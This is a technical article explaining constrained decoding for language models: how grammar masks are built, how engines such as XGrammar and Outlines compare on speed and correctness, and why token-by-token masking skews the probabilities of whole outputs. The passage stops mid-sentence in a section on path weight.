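# Constrained decoding: how grammar masks and truncation change what a language model produces

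## How a language model picks tokens, and what a constraint does to the choice

Constrained decoding controls the text a large language model produces by forbidding some of its options during generation, without changing the model itself. At each step, the software running the model removes every token (a short piece of text) that would break a given rule and picks the next token from those that remain. The rule usually describes a format that another program has to read, such as JSON (a common text format for data, in which named fields sit inside braces), a query in the database language SQL, or a call to a software function with arguments of the right type. One missing brace can make such an output useless. Top-k and nucleus sampling, two common sampler settings, also remove options at each step, but they remove tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

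### From scores to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary that typically runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given the text so far (the prompt plus whatever output already exists), the network computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

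$$p(v \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(\ell_t(v))}{\sum_{w} \exp(\ell_t(w))}$$

Here $\ell_t(v)$ is the logit of token $v$ at step $t$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the text before that step. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities along the way:

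$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The probability of an output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 is their product, 0.36. The software has to choose the first token before it has a probability for the third, so it does not compute this product in advance.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, so that a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is, by dividing every logit by a positive number $T$ before the softmax:

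$$p_T(v \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(\ell_t(v)/T)}{\sum_{w} \exp(\ell_t(w)/T)}$$

A temperature of $T = 1$ leaves the distribution unchanged. A token that is twice as probable as another at $T = 1$ is four times as probable at $T = 0.5$, and as $T$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy choice. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the effect with the prompt "Once upon a time", which leads to a wise king and his kingdom at a low temperature and to rivers that run backwards at a temperature of 1.

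### The mask and the allowed mass

A mask is the list of tokens that the software allows at one step. Suppose a developer has asked for a JSON object with a single numeric field called `value`, and the model is at the first token of its answer. With the vocabulary cut down to five tokens, the step might look like this:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Allowed? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
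| `Sure` | 2.30 | 0.50 | no | 0 |
| `The` | 1.39 | 0.20 | no | 0 |
| `{` | 1.10 | 0.15 | yes | 0.60 |
| `{"` | 0.69 | 0.10 | yes | 0.40 |
| `[` | 0.00 | 0.05 | no | 0 |

In practice the software sets the logits of the forbidden tokens to minus infinity, and the softmax then gives them probability zero. The same result comes from deleting their probabilities and dividing the rest by their sum, a step called renormalisation. If $A_t$ is the set of allowed tokens at step $t$, then for every token $v$ in $A_t$

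$$q(v \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{p(v \mid y_{<t})}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{v \in A_t} p(v \mid y_{<t})$$

The allowed mass $Z_t$ is the total probability that the model assigned to the allowed tokens before masking. In the table, $Z_t$ is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, so the token with probability 0.15 rises to 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.60. Within a single step, masking preserves the ratios between the allowed tokens' probabilities, so the ratio in the table stays at three to two.

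An allowed mass near 1 means the model would almost certainly have produced an allowed token without the mask. A value near zero means the mask forces a token the model would almost never have produced. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call the same quantity "feasible mass". In their toy example, where the output had to be a JSON object from the first character, it stayed below 0.53 at every token and was close to zero for the early ones. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, point out that if the allowed mass is zero ($Z_t = 0$), the software has no token to draw and generation is stuck.

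Masking works with greedy decoding too. In the table, the mask changes the greedy choice from `Sure` to `{`. If the model's most probable token is already allowed, the mask doesn't change the greedy choice at that step.

### Languages, grammars and valid prefixes

Building a mask requires an exact description of which outputs are valid. The valid outputs form a formal language, which is a set of strings, often an infinite one. The constraint is that the output must belong to this set.

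A regular expression describes such a set with a pattern made of characters, alternatives and repetitions. For the one-field object, with whole numbers only, it could be:

`\{"value": (0|[1-9][0-9]*)\}`

This pattern matches `{"value": 7}` and `{"value": 1024}` but not `{"value": seven}`. A context-free grammar describes a language by rewriting rules instead. It consists of a start symbol, a set of placeholder symbols, a set of final characters and a list of rules that say what may replace each placeholder:

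```
object  → {"value": content}
content → number | object
number  → 0 | nonzero digits
nonzero → 1 | 2 | ... | 9
digits  → (nothing) | 0 digits | nonzero digits
```

The rule for `content` lets an object contain another object, as in `{"value": {"value": 7}}`, and so on to any depth. No regular expression of the classical kind can do this. It corresponds to a machine with a fixed number of states, which cannot keep count of an unlimited number of open braces. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives this as the company's reason for converting developers' schemas into context-free grammars. (A JSON schema is a description of the fields an object must have and the type of each.)

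A valid prefix is a string that some further text could turn into a member of the language. For example, `{"val` is a valid prefix, but `{"value": 7,` is not, because the comma must be followed by another field and the grammar has none. The mask allows a token if the text so far plus that token is still a valid prefix, and it allows the end token only if the text so far is already complete. The list of allowed tokens therefore changes as the text grows, so `{` is allowed at the start but not after `{"val`. Computing the list quickly is difficult, partly because a token such as `{"` covers more than one symbol of the grammar. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that if the software computes the list correctly, every output that stops at the end token belongs to the language.

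### Asking, discarding and masking

The simplest way to get a valid output is to ask for it in the prompt, perhaps with an example or two. This adds a few input tokens and guarantees nothing. On OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas in August 2024, the company's older gpt-4-0613 model scored below 40%, and a newer one that OpenAI had trained to follow schemas reached 93%. With a mask added, the newer model scored 100%. Those models and scores are now old, but the difference in kind remains. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments* that prompting and fine-tuning make a bad continuation less probable, whereas a mask prevents the software from emitting it.

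Rejection sampling draws complete outputs without the constraint, checks each one and discards those that fail. The outputs it keeps occur in the same proportions as in the model's own distribution. Each valid output takes $1/Z$ draws on average, where the valid fraction $Z$ is the probability that one unconstrained output satisfies the whole constraint. That is about 1.08 draws when $Z$ is 0.93 and 100 draws when $Z$ is 0.01. No fixed number of attempts guarantees a valid output. A model that averages 93% valid outputs across schemas can still fail nearly every time on particular ones, and retrying hardly helps with those.

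Masking needs only one pass and never discards an output for its format. It does require access to the probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and software that can compile the grammar. Compilation takes time: OpenAI reported in 2024 that a typical new schema took under ten seconds on its first request and a complicated one up to a minute. Masking also has a less visible drawback. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, place the two methods at opposite ends of a spectrum: rejection sampling is faithful to the model but wasteful, while masking is efficient but can change how often each valid output appears.

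A mask guarantees only that finished outputs follow the grammar, not that their content is true. If the grammar permits a string of unlimited length, the mask never forces the text to end. When Zhang and colleagues tested SQL generation with a constraint that allowed any identifier as a column name, all 90 queries were well-formed but named a column that the database did not contain. Listing the real columns in the constraint would have prevented this error, but someone has to supply that list first.

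### Where the mask sits

Most of the difficulties with constrained decoding arise because the mask acts on the network's output, after the network has computed its probabilities. The network computes them as if any continuation were still possible, without accounting for what the mask will forbid at later tokens.

Suppose a form has a field for a city, the schema allows only Paris and Santiago, and the prompt is about San Francisco. The model puts most of its probability on the token `San`, which the mask allows because `Santiago` begins with those letters. At the next step, nearly all the probability is on ` Francisco`, which the mask forbids, and `tiago` is the only token left. The output is valid, but the model had given that city almost no probability. The share of probability on allowed tokens collapses only after the decisive token, `San`, is already in the text. *The Parser Already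 Knows* (2026) describes this as a gap between past and future grammaticality. The mask checks that the text is grammatical so far, but not how likely each allowed token is to lead to a valid ending.

The constraint still affects the network indirectly, because every token chosen under the mask becomes part of its input at the next step. After `{"value": `, a competent model puts most of its probability on digits anyway, so the mask changes little. Forced tokens can also do harm. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a model that had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply with only a one-field JSON object. Under the mask it answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it first wrote an unconstrained draft, it gave the correct answer, 14. They attribute the error to the run of improbable formatting tokens, which put the model in an unfamiliar context just before the answer. That may be so,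 but the draft also let the model work through the problem, and this one example cannot separate the two explanations.

A constraint can also reach the network as plain text in the prompt, and providers use this method. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Structured outputs*, a request with a schema automatically adds a system prompt describing the expected format. Switching the feature on therefore changes the model's input as well as masking its output, so comparing answers with the feature on and off measures the combined effect of both changes.

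### From parsing research to tool calls

The technique is older than large language models. Geng, Josifoski and colleagues (2023), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning*, trace it to work by Tromble and Eisner in 2006. From 2017, machine translation researchers used it to force particular words or phrases into a translation. Others built constrained decoders for single tasks, such as PICARD, a 2021 system for turning questions into SQL. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Synchromesh, a 2022 system with rules about the scope and type of names in a program, and LMQL, a 2023 query language in which programmers write constraints as conditions.

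Geng and colleagues argued that one mechanism could handle nearly all of this. They wrote grammars for 14 language-processing tasks and used a general parser to determine the allowed tokens, so a user only had to write the grammar. They could not apply the method to OpenAI's models because the company's interface did not expose the probabilities over the full vocabulary, so for closed models the provider had to build the mask.

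OpenAI's JSON mode, released in 2023, made valid JSON more likely but didn't make the output follow a particular schema. In August 2024, OpenAI added the grammar mask with Structured Outputs, crediting open-source libraries such as Outlines and Guidance as its inspiration. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* page from November 2025 shows that it opened a public beta of the feature that month for two models. Anthropic now offers it on all the models in its API.

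Tool calls, in which a model outputs a request for a program to run a function, are now a main use of constrained decoding. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers. Without the constraint the model may send the word "two", but with it the argument is always the number 2. OpenAI's *Function calling* recommends always leaving the equivalent setting on, and also lets developers supply a grammar or regular expression for a tool's input. Google's *Structured outputs* says Gemini's output will follow a supplied schema but doesn't describe the mechanism, and it still tells developers to check the values.

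Both OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide and Anthropic's warn that the output may not match the schema if the model refuses on safety grounds or the response hits the token limit. The software developer Simon Willison, in *OpenAI structured outputs*, quoted OpenAI's Ted Sanders on a rarer failure, in which the model gets stuck printing technically valid output in a loop. Anthropic's guide adds that when a schema lists the permitted values of a field, the output may differ from them in capitalisation, such as "Topic" for "topic", with no error. A mask built exactly from those strings would prevent this, so Anthropic's software presumably enforces a slightly looser constraint than the developer's schema.

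## Turning a grammar or schema into a mask over tokens

Constrained decoding needs a new mask at every step. To build it, a program called a grammar engine checks whether the text so far would still be a valid prefix after adding each token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that means 128,000 checks per step. There is little time for them, since *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) timed an eight-billion-parameter model at about 16 milliseconds per token without any constraint.

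Suppose a travel site wants a city and a number of days:

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {"city": {"type": "string"},
                "days": {"type": "integer"}},
 "required": ["city", "days"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

A valid output is `{"city": "Paris", "days": 3}`. The engine compiles the schema once into a machine that reads text character by character and records how far into the format the text has got. (The compiler drops any state from which no valid ending exists.) During generation the software then repeats four steps:

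1. For every token, run its characters through a copy of the machine, starting from the current state. If some character has no legal move, forbid the token.
2. Apply the resulting mask to the logits.
3. Let the sampler pick a token.
4. Run the chosen token's characters through the real machine and keep the new state.

Most of the engineering goes into making the first step fast.

### Patterns and finite automata

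For a regular expression, the machine can be a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them. This one reads a whole number without leading zeros, followed by a closing brace:

| State | On `0` | On `1` to `9` | On `}` |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | go to zero | go to number | no move |
| zero | no move | no move | go to done |
| number | stay | stay | go to done |
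| done | no move | no move | no move |

In the state "number", the engine allows the token `24}` because each of its three characters has a legal move. In the state "zero", it forbids the token because the first character, `2`, has no legal move. The legal continuations depend only on the state, so they are the same after `7` as after `1048576`.

Because there are few states, an engine can test every token in the vocabulary from each state before generation starts, store the results, and look up the mask at each step. Outlines, an open-source engine from 2023, does this after converting JSON schemas into regular expressions. The conversion works for the travel schema because its nesting has a fixed depth.

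### Why nested brackets need a stack

In the grammar from the previous section, an object's `value` could be another object. After `{"value": {"value": {"value": 7`, the text must close with exactly three braces. An automaton with 100 states must use the same state for at least two of any 101 nesting depths. From that state, it accepts the same number of closing braces for both depths, which is wrong for at least one of them.

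A pushdown automaton adds a stack, pushing a marker at each opening brace and removing one at each closing brace. The end token is legal only when the stack is empty. The engine can't precompute a mask for every possible stack, because the number of possible stacks is unlimited. It has to inspect the stack during generation, since many vocabularies contain a token such as `}}}`, which is legal three levels deep but illegal two levels deep.

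The way a developer writes the grammar also affects how much work the engine does. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars for the same language give the same masks, but one can be far slower to run. They compare two grammars for arbitrary strings of the letters a and b. One adds a letter at a time and needs a constant amount of work per step. The other builds a string by joining two shorter ones, which can be done in many ways, and an engine that records them all adds $t(t-1)/2$ new alternatives at step $t$. At the thousandth letter that is 499,500 alternatives, even though the mask excludes nothing.

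### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) explains that most parsers work in two layers. A lexer groups characters into symbols called terminals, such as a string, a number or a comma. The parser then checks only the order of the terminals. A lexer normally takes the longest match, so it reads `++` as one increment operator rather than two plus signs. After reading `12`, it cannot tell whether the number is complete until it reads a character that cannot extend the number.

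Tokenizers form a language model's tokens from character sequences that are frequent in ordinary text, without regard to any grammar, so one token may contain several of the grammar's terminals or stop in the middle of one.

Say the text so far is `{"city": "Paris`, and the engine requires the fields in the order of the schema. The lexer is inside a string, and the parser expects a comma after it. With an invented vocabulary of four tokens, the step looks like this:

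| Token | Model's probability | Effect | After an exact mask | After a mask without bridge tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `",` | 0.88 | ends the string, adds a comma | 0.92 | 0 |
| `,` | 0.06 | continues the string | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| `"}` | 0.04 | ends the string and the object | 0 | 0 |
| `"` | 0.02 | ends the string | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The token `"}` fails because the `days` field is still missing. The token `",` is legal, but it spans the end of one terminal and all of the next. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) calls such tokens bridge tokens. A simple engine that matches each token against one terminal at a time forbids them. As the last column shows, the most probable choice is then a comma inside the string, and the model will probably go on to write "Paris, France". The output is still valid JSON, but the engine has changed the field's content because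 it could not handle a punctuation token.

The model may also sample the quotation mark alone and then the comma as a separate token. This produces the same characters as `",` but a token sequence that was rare in training. A tokenizer splits a given text in one fixed way, and if it has a token for `",`, it nearly always uses it. A lone `"` in the training data therefore signaled that something other than a comma came next. Forcing the split puts the model in an unfamiliar context, which also affects the tokens that follow. An exact mask allows both splits, and the model's probabilities determine which one is sampled.

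Beurer-Kellner and colleagues measured how forbidding bridge tokens affects accuracy on grade-school math problems with answers in JSON. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, solved 41.5% of the problems without a constraint, 30.8% under a mask that forbade bridge tokens, and 41.8% with DOMINO, the team's own engine, which allows bridge tokens. DOMINO also enforced the format, so the format alone cannot explain the loss of nearly eleven points. These results cover only one old model and one task.

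Templates cause a similar problem. To save time, some libraries insert fixed text such as field names instead of generating it with the model, and a separate tokenizer splits that text into tokens. In one example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, this raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, from about 4 to about 25. Token healing, used in the Guidance library, removes the last token before a boundary and requires the model's next tokens to begin with the removed characters. This repairs the boundary but leaves the rest of the inserted text unchanged.

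### What each engine computes in advance

An engine can do most of its work before generation, which delays the first token, or during generation, which may delay every token.

*XGrammar* (2024) describes an engine that separates tokens it can check in advance from tokens that depend on the context. Inside the city string, `Lyon` is always legal and a raw line break never is, so the engine stores both results. The token `",` closes the string and adds a comma, and whether that comma is legal depends on where the string sits in the larger structure. The engine checks only tokens of this kind against the stack at each step.

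DOMINO and GreatGramma, an engine by Park and colleagues, start from the lexer. For every lexer state and every token, they work out in advance which sequences of terminals the token could produce. For example, inside a string, the token `", "` produces "end of string, comma, start of string". At run time the parser only has to check these short sequences, which many tokens share. SynCode, an earlier engine, also builds a table that links tokens to terminals, but Park and colleagues found that GreatGramma's preparation was 17.71 times faster on average. They also found errors in existing engines, some of which forbade legal tokens or never finished compiling simple grammars.

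llguidance, the engine behind the Guidance library, prepares very little. As Hua, Su and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks*, it stores the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same opening characters share a branch, so that one illegal character eliminates the whole branch. It tracks the text with an Earley parser, which keeps a list of all partly matched rules at each position and where each match began.

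XGrammar-2, the successor to XGrammar, is designed for software agents, whose requests may each come with a different set of tools. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, simulated 100 requests, each with 500 tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908. No request could reuse a complete grammar from an earlier one, but 95.6% of the grammars' parts were reusable. XGrammar-2 therefore stores masks for parts of grammars and reuses them when the same parts appear in other requests. It also computes most masks only when generation first reaches the state that needs them. If a schema allows an array of up to a million items, XGrammar-2 keeps a counter instead of creating a state for every item.

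| Engine | Accepts | Before generation | At each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | regular expressions, schemas converted to them, context-free grammars | masks for every automaton state (regular expressions only) | looks up the mask |
| SynCode | context-free grammars | table linking tokens to terminals | parser consults the table |
| DOMINO | regular expressions, context-free grammars | tree of terminal sequences for each lexer state | parser prunes the tree |
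| GreatGramma | context-free grammars | table of terminal sequences for each lexer state and token | parser selects legal sequences |
| XGrammar | context-free grammars | verdicts on most tokens in every grammar state | tests the remaining tokens against the stack |
| llguidance | context-free grammars | very little | Earley parser walks the vocabulary tree |
| XGrammar-2 | context-free grammars, switching between free text and schemas | masks for a few slow states | reuses stored masks or builds new ones |

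### Speed

On medium-sized schemas from GitHub, Geng and colleagues found a median compilation time of 8 seconds for Outlines and 0.01 seconds for Guidance. Generation then took 47 milliseconds per token with Outlines and under 8 with Guidance, compared with 17 without constraints. Guidance was faster than the unconstrained model because it inserts text directly wherever the grammar allows only one continuation. The inserted text still has to be split into tokens, which raises the same difficulty as templates do.

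Those measurements are from January 2025. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports a September test of five small models, in which XGrammar compiled schemas in 4 to 8 milliseconds and typically reduced throughput by 1.6 to 3.7%. Outlines still took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average to compile them, and 19.5 seconds at worst. It reduced throughput by another 9 to 13% on four of the five models.

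Sets of tools are harder to handle than single schemas. In Li and colleagues' tests, XGrammar needed more than a second to compile them and XGrammar-2 about 10 milliseconds, while llguidance took between a quarter of a millisecond and over a millisecond per token, depending on the format. Requests with XGrammar-2 took at most 6% longer than unconstrained ones. On a collection of JSON schemas, postponing the masks alone reduced preparation from 4,960 to 612 milliseconds but raised the time per mask from 0.05 to 0.72 milliseconds. Adding the shared cache and the counters reduced these times to 5.4 and 0.13 milliseconds. A mask that takes a fraction of a millisecond adds almost no delay if the CPU computes it while the GPU runs the model. These are the developers' own tests, and the comparison with llguidance deserves some caution because it gave empty outputs with one model in their setup,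 which may point to a faulty integration.

### Masks that are too strict or too loose

A fast engine is of little use if its mask is wrong. Hua and colleagues define an exact mask as follows. Let $x$ be the text so far, $b(v)$ the characters of token $v$ (strictly, its bytes) and $L$ the set of valid outputs. Then

$$M[v] = 1 \iff \text{there is a string } y \text{ such that } x\,b(v)\,y \in L$$

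The mask allows the end token only if the output so far, $x$, is in $L$. A mask that is too strict forbids some token that could still lead to a string in $L$, so the model can't produce certain valid answers. A mask that is too loose allows a token after which no continuation gives a string in $L$, so the output is no longer guaranteed to be valid.

Geng and colleagues counted two observable outcomes, because nobody can compare a mask with a schema on infinitely many outputs. In the table below, "accepted" means that the engine took the schema without an error, and "valid" means that the output also matched the schema. The hard schemas have 100 to 500 fields each.

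| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid | Hard GitHub schemas: accepted | Hard GitHub schemas: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no mask | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |

The open-source engines all ran with the same one-billion-parameter model, so OpenAI's row is not directly comparable, but it shows a different policy. OpenAI rejected most of the difficult schemas and fulfilled nearly all those it accepted. Outlines failed most of its cases by exceeding a 40-second time limit. XGrammar accepted schemas readily but often enforced them only in part. On the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories, XGrammar's masks were too loose at least once in 38 categories and too strict in 5. Guidance's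 masks were too loose in 1 category and too strict in 7, but it failed to compile at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with 3 for XGrammar.

The Guidance project hosts the code for the benchmark, in which its own engine did best, and all the engines have changed since. In the September 2026 test, all five models produced 100% valid outputs with both XGrammar and Outlines, compared with 79% to 93% without a mask. That is good evidence for the schemas tested, but little evidence about schemas with hundreds of fields.

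Engines sometimes use an inexact mask because an exact one would require too much computation. JSON Schema lets the fields of an object appear in any order, so an exact mask has to track which required fields the text already contains. With ten required fields, there are 1,024 possible combinations. NVIDIA's Dynamo serving software fixes the order by default, according to its documentation, *Structural Tag (Guided Decoding for Tool Calls)*. This excludes valid objects that use another order. Developers can switch to free order, but this weakens the checks for missing and duplicate fields, so the mask can allow invalid objects.

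### Rules that depend on what the model has written

Code has rules that no fixed grammar can express. For example, a variable must be declared before it is used, but the grammar's author can't list names the model hasn't invented yet. Zhang and colleagues prove that no finite collection of grammars compiled in advance can both exclude every undeclared name and allow every declared one.

Their system fills in the grammar during generation. When the model declares a name, the system adds it to a list, and wherever the program later needs a name of that kind, the mask permits only names on the list. In one program for a graphics chip, an ordinary grammar allowed 32,451 tokens at the start of a variable name, and the model used one that it had not declared. With the list, it could write only declared variables. The share of database queries that returned the right result rose from 76% to 100%.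 Throughput was 10.6 to 17.8% lower than with XGrammar.

More capable models make this kind of mistake too. When Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash for code in the little-used language TileLang, it kept writing `T.Buffer`, which belongs to a related language, instead of TileLang's `T.Tensor`.

Types narrow the choice further. If a function expects a number, an engine can forbid expressions that could never produce one. Hua and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Mündler and colleagues that uses type inference in this way. The engine has to work out which types the unfinished expression could still produce, because checking the type of the next name is not enough. In JavaScript, for example, a string variable `name` is a valid start where a number is expected, since the model may continue with `name.length`.

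New rules can also arrive after the parser has read the text they affect. Suppose the text ends in `print(to`, the grammar contains the variable `tolerance`, and a program-analysis tool then reports that `total` is also available. The simple solution is to add the rule and reparse the text from the beginning. GramDelta, which Hua and colleagues built for this case, instead keeps an index of the positions where each kind of symbol could come next. It finds the position after `print(`, inserts the new rule there, matches it against the `t` and `o` already written, and allows `tal` as the next token.

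Hua and colleagues prove that an update gives the same result as a complete new parse. Their updates were 10.7 to 11.5 times faster at the median than rebuilding. However, GramDelta can only add rules, and adding a rule can never make an exact mask stricter, so the software needs some other way to remove a variable that goes out of scope.

### What servers enforce for tool calls

A model that can call tools usually writes ordinary text first and may never call one, so a single schema for the whole output doesn't fit. XGrammar-2 and the servers that use it rely on structural tags, which let the model write freely until it produces a marker that opens a tool call. The mask then enforces that tool's schema until the call ends, and the model returns to free text. MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026), the developers' announcement, lists the widely used model servers vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM among those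 that have integrated the engine.

A server that supports masks may not apply them to every request. According to vLLM's *Tool Calling* page, the server always enforces the schema if the request names a particular function or requires at least one call. If the model decides whether to call a tool, as is usual for agents, the server enforces schemas only when at least one tool has the setting `strict: true`. Otherwise vLLM extracts the calls from free text, and their arguments may be malformed. An older version of the page listed no enforcement for this mode. Ubicloud's *Fixing Tool-Call Accuracy in vLLM* recounts that the hosting company kept its own modified copy of vLLM to get valid calls from Kimi and DeepSeek models until version 0.31 added the feature.

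NVIDIA's Dynamo turns structural tags on by default, but a default installation with TensorRT-LLM ignores them. For tools marked strict, Dynamo rejects schemas with certain keywords, including `oneOf`, `not` and `uniqueItems`. If it can't safely represent part of an accepted schema, it keeps the call's outer format and loosens the mask for that part.

SGLang uses XGrammar by default and enforces a grammar when a request requires a tool call or names a function. Its documentation warns that if the output reaches its length limit, or a developer's stop sequence occurs inside an argument, the server may return arguments that are cut off but still parse as valid JSON. A program that checks only the JSON would then run the tool with incomplete arguments, such as half an address.

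## Why masking token by token changes the odds of whole outputs

Even when an engine computes every mask exactly, masked sampling can produce some valid outputs far more often than rejection sampling would, and others far less often.

### The exact conditional distribution

Let $L$ be the set of valid outputs and $P(y)$ the probability that the model produces the complete output $y$ without a mask. The exact conditional distribution keeps the valid outputs and rescales them once, by the valid fraction $Z$:

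$$P(y \mid L) = \frac{P(y)}{Z} \quad \text{for } y \in L, \qquad Z = \sum_{y \in L} P(y)$$

Invalid outputs get probability zero. The probability of every valid output is divided by the same number, so an output that was twice as probable as another before the constraint is still twice as probable after it.

Validity alone would be a weak demand, since a program that always printed the same valid output would meet it. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, therefore also ask for the smallest possible departure from the original model. They measure it by the KL divergence, which says how far one distribution lies from another and is zero when the two are equal. For any distribution $R$ that produces only valid outputs, a line of algebra gives

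$$\mathrm{KL}(R \,\|\, P) = \mathrm{KL}\big(R \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid L)\big) + \log\frac{1}{Z}$$

The last term is the same for every $R$, and the term before it is zero only if $R$ is the exact conditional distribution. Exact conditioning therefore stays closest to the model, by this measure, of all the methods that guarantee the format. But if most of the model's probability within $L$ is on wrong answers, exact conditioning returns mostly wrong answers.

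### The next-token rule

To sample from this distribution without discarding any outputs, the software would need its next-token probabilities. These depend on the future validity $F(x)$, the probability that the unconstrained model will complete the prefix $x$ into a valid output. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the group behind GreatGramma, calls this expected future grammaticality. $F(x)$ is 0 if no continuation of $x$ is valid, 1 if $x$ is a finished valid output, and $Z$ before the first token.

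By Bayes' rule, the probability that the next token is $v$, given that the output will turn out valid, is

$$P(v \mid y_{<t}, L) = p(v \mid y_{<t}) \cdot \frac{F(y_{<t}\,v)}{F(y_{<t})}$$

The software would multiply the model's probability for each token by the future validity after that token, then rescale. Over a complete output, the values of $F$ cancel in pairs, leaving $P(y)/Z$, which is the definition above. Alpay and Senturk identify the rule as a Doob h-transform, probability theory's standard way to condition a random process on how it ends.

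Masked sampling replaces $F(y_{<t}\,v)$ with a cruder factor, which is 1 if any valid continuation exists, however unlikely, and 0 if none does. If the model would reach a valid ending nine times in ten after one token and once in a billion times after another, both tokens get a factor of 1.

A stricter mask doesn't remove the problem. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents one that also forbids tokens after which no valid output fits in the remaining token budget, so the model can't keep opening braces until there is no room to close them. The paper points out that this mask still only allows or forbids each token.

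### Seventeen strings of five bits

The standard small example comes from Park and colleagues, and *The Parser Already Knows* works through it with a uniform model. The model generates five bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The grammar accepts `00000` and any five-bit string that starts with 1, so there are 1 + 16 = 17 valid strings. Each has probability 1/32 without a constraint, so exact conditioning gives each a probability of 1/17.

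Under the mask, both bits are legal at the first step, and the model picks 0 half the time. After a 0, the only legal string is `00000`, so the mask forces four more zeros. `00000` therefore has probability 1/2, and each of the other sixteen legal strings has probability 1/32.

| First bit | Model's probability | Future validity | Exact conditioning | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
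| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 16/17 | 1/2 |

All of the error occurs at the first bit. After a 0, the model would write four more zeros only one time in sixteen, and the mask does not account for this.

Park and colleagues tested the grammar on Mixtral-8x7B with a prompt asking for a binary string that ends in 1. Without the mask, about 90% of the model's strings ended in 1. With the mask, only 30% did, although eight of the seventeen strings the grammar allows start and end with 1. Once the first token was 0, the grammar allowed only `00000`.

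### "No objection"

The same thing happened in the city form, where the token `San` committed the model to Santiago. For an example with full numbers, suppose a program asks a model whether it approves a plan, and the schema permits only "Yes, with changes" or "No objection". To keep the arithmetic short, assume each piece of these phrases is one token.

Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 0.7 and "Yes" 0.3. After "No", the probability of stopping is 0.9 and the probability of " objection" is 0.01. After "Yes", the probability of ", with changes" is 0.5. The model always stops after "No objection" or "Yes, with changes".

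Both first words are legal, so the mask changes nothing at the first step, and "No" comes up 70% of the time. After "No", the mask blocks stopping and leaves " objection" as the only choice, so masked sampling returns "No objection" 70% of the time.

Without a mask, the model writes "No objection" with probability 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 and "Yes, with changes" with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The valid fraction is their sum, 0.157. Exact conditioning divides each probability by that sum, so "No objection" gets about 4.5% and "Yes, with changes" gets about 95.5%.

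The model's most likely answer was a plain "No", with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, but the schema did not permit it. Exact conditioning does not recover it either, because it restores the odds only among the permitted answers. Both of those answers let the plan go ahead, so the program will record an approval whichever method it uses. The model could have refused only under a different schema.

In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) gave a model the opening "The Fed says" and masked any token that would make a word longer than five letters. One continuation ran "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg...". The mask allowed the token "mortg" because it has exactly five letters, but then blocked the only natural continuation, the rest of "mortgage". Another output split "inflation" into "infl- ation", which kept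 each piece within the limit.

Banning a single word is enough to cause the effect, as Kim and colleagues point out with a constraint that forbids the token "bad". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model describing a film starts with "not" 30% of the time and follows it with "bad" in 80% of those cases. The other 70% of the time, it writes "good". Under the mask, 30% of the descriptions still start with "not", but those that would have been mild praise ("not bad") become criticism, such as "not good" or "not worth seeing". Under exact conditioning, the share starting with "not" falls to 0.06 / 0.76, or about 8%, because "not bad" made up most of the probability of starting with "not".

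### Path weight: how much the mask changes each output

The size of the distortion follows from multiplying the masked probabilities along a complete output. At each step, masking divides the model's probability by the allowed mass $Z_t$. Over the whole output, including the end token, this gives

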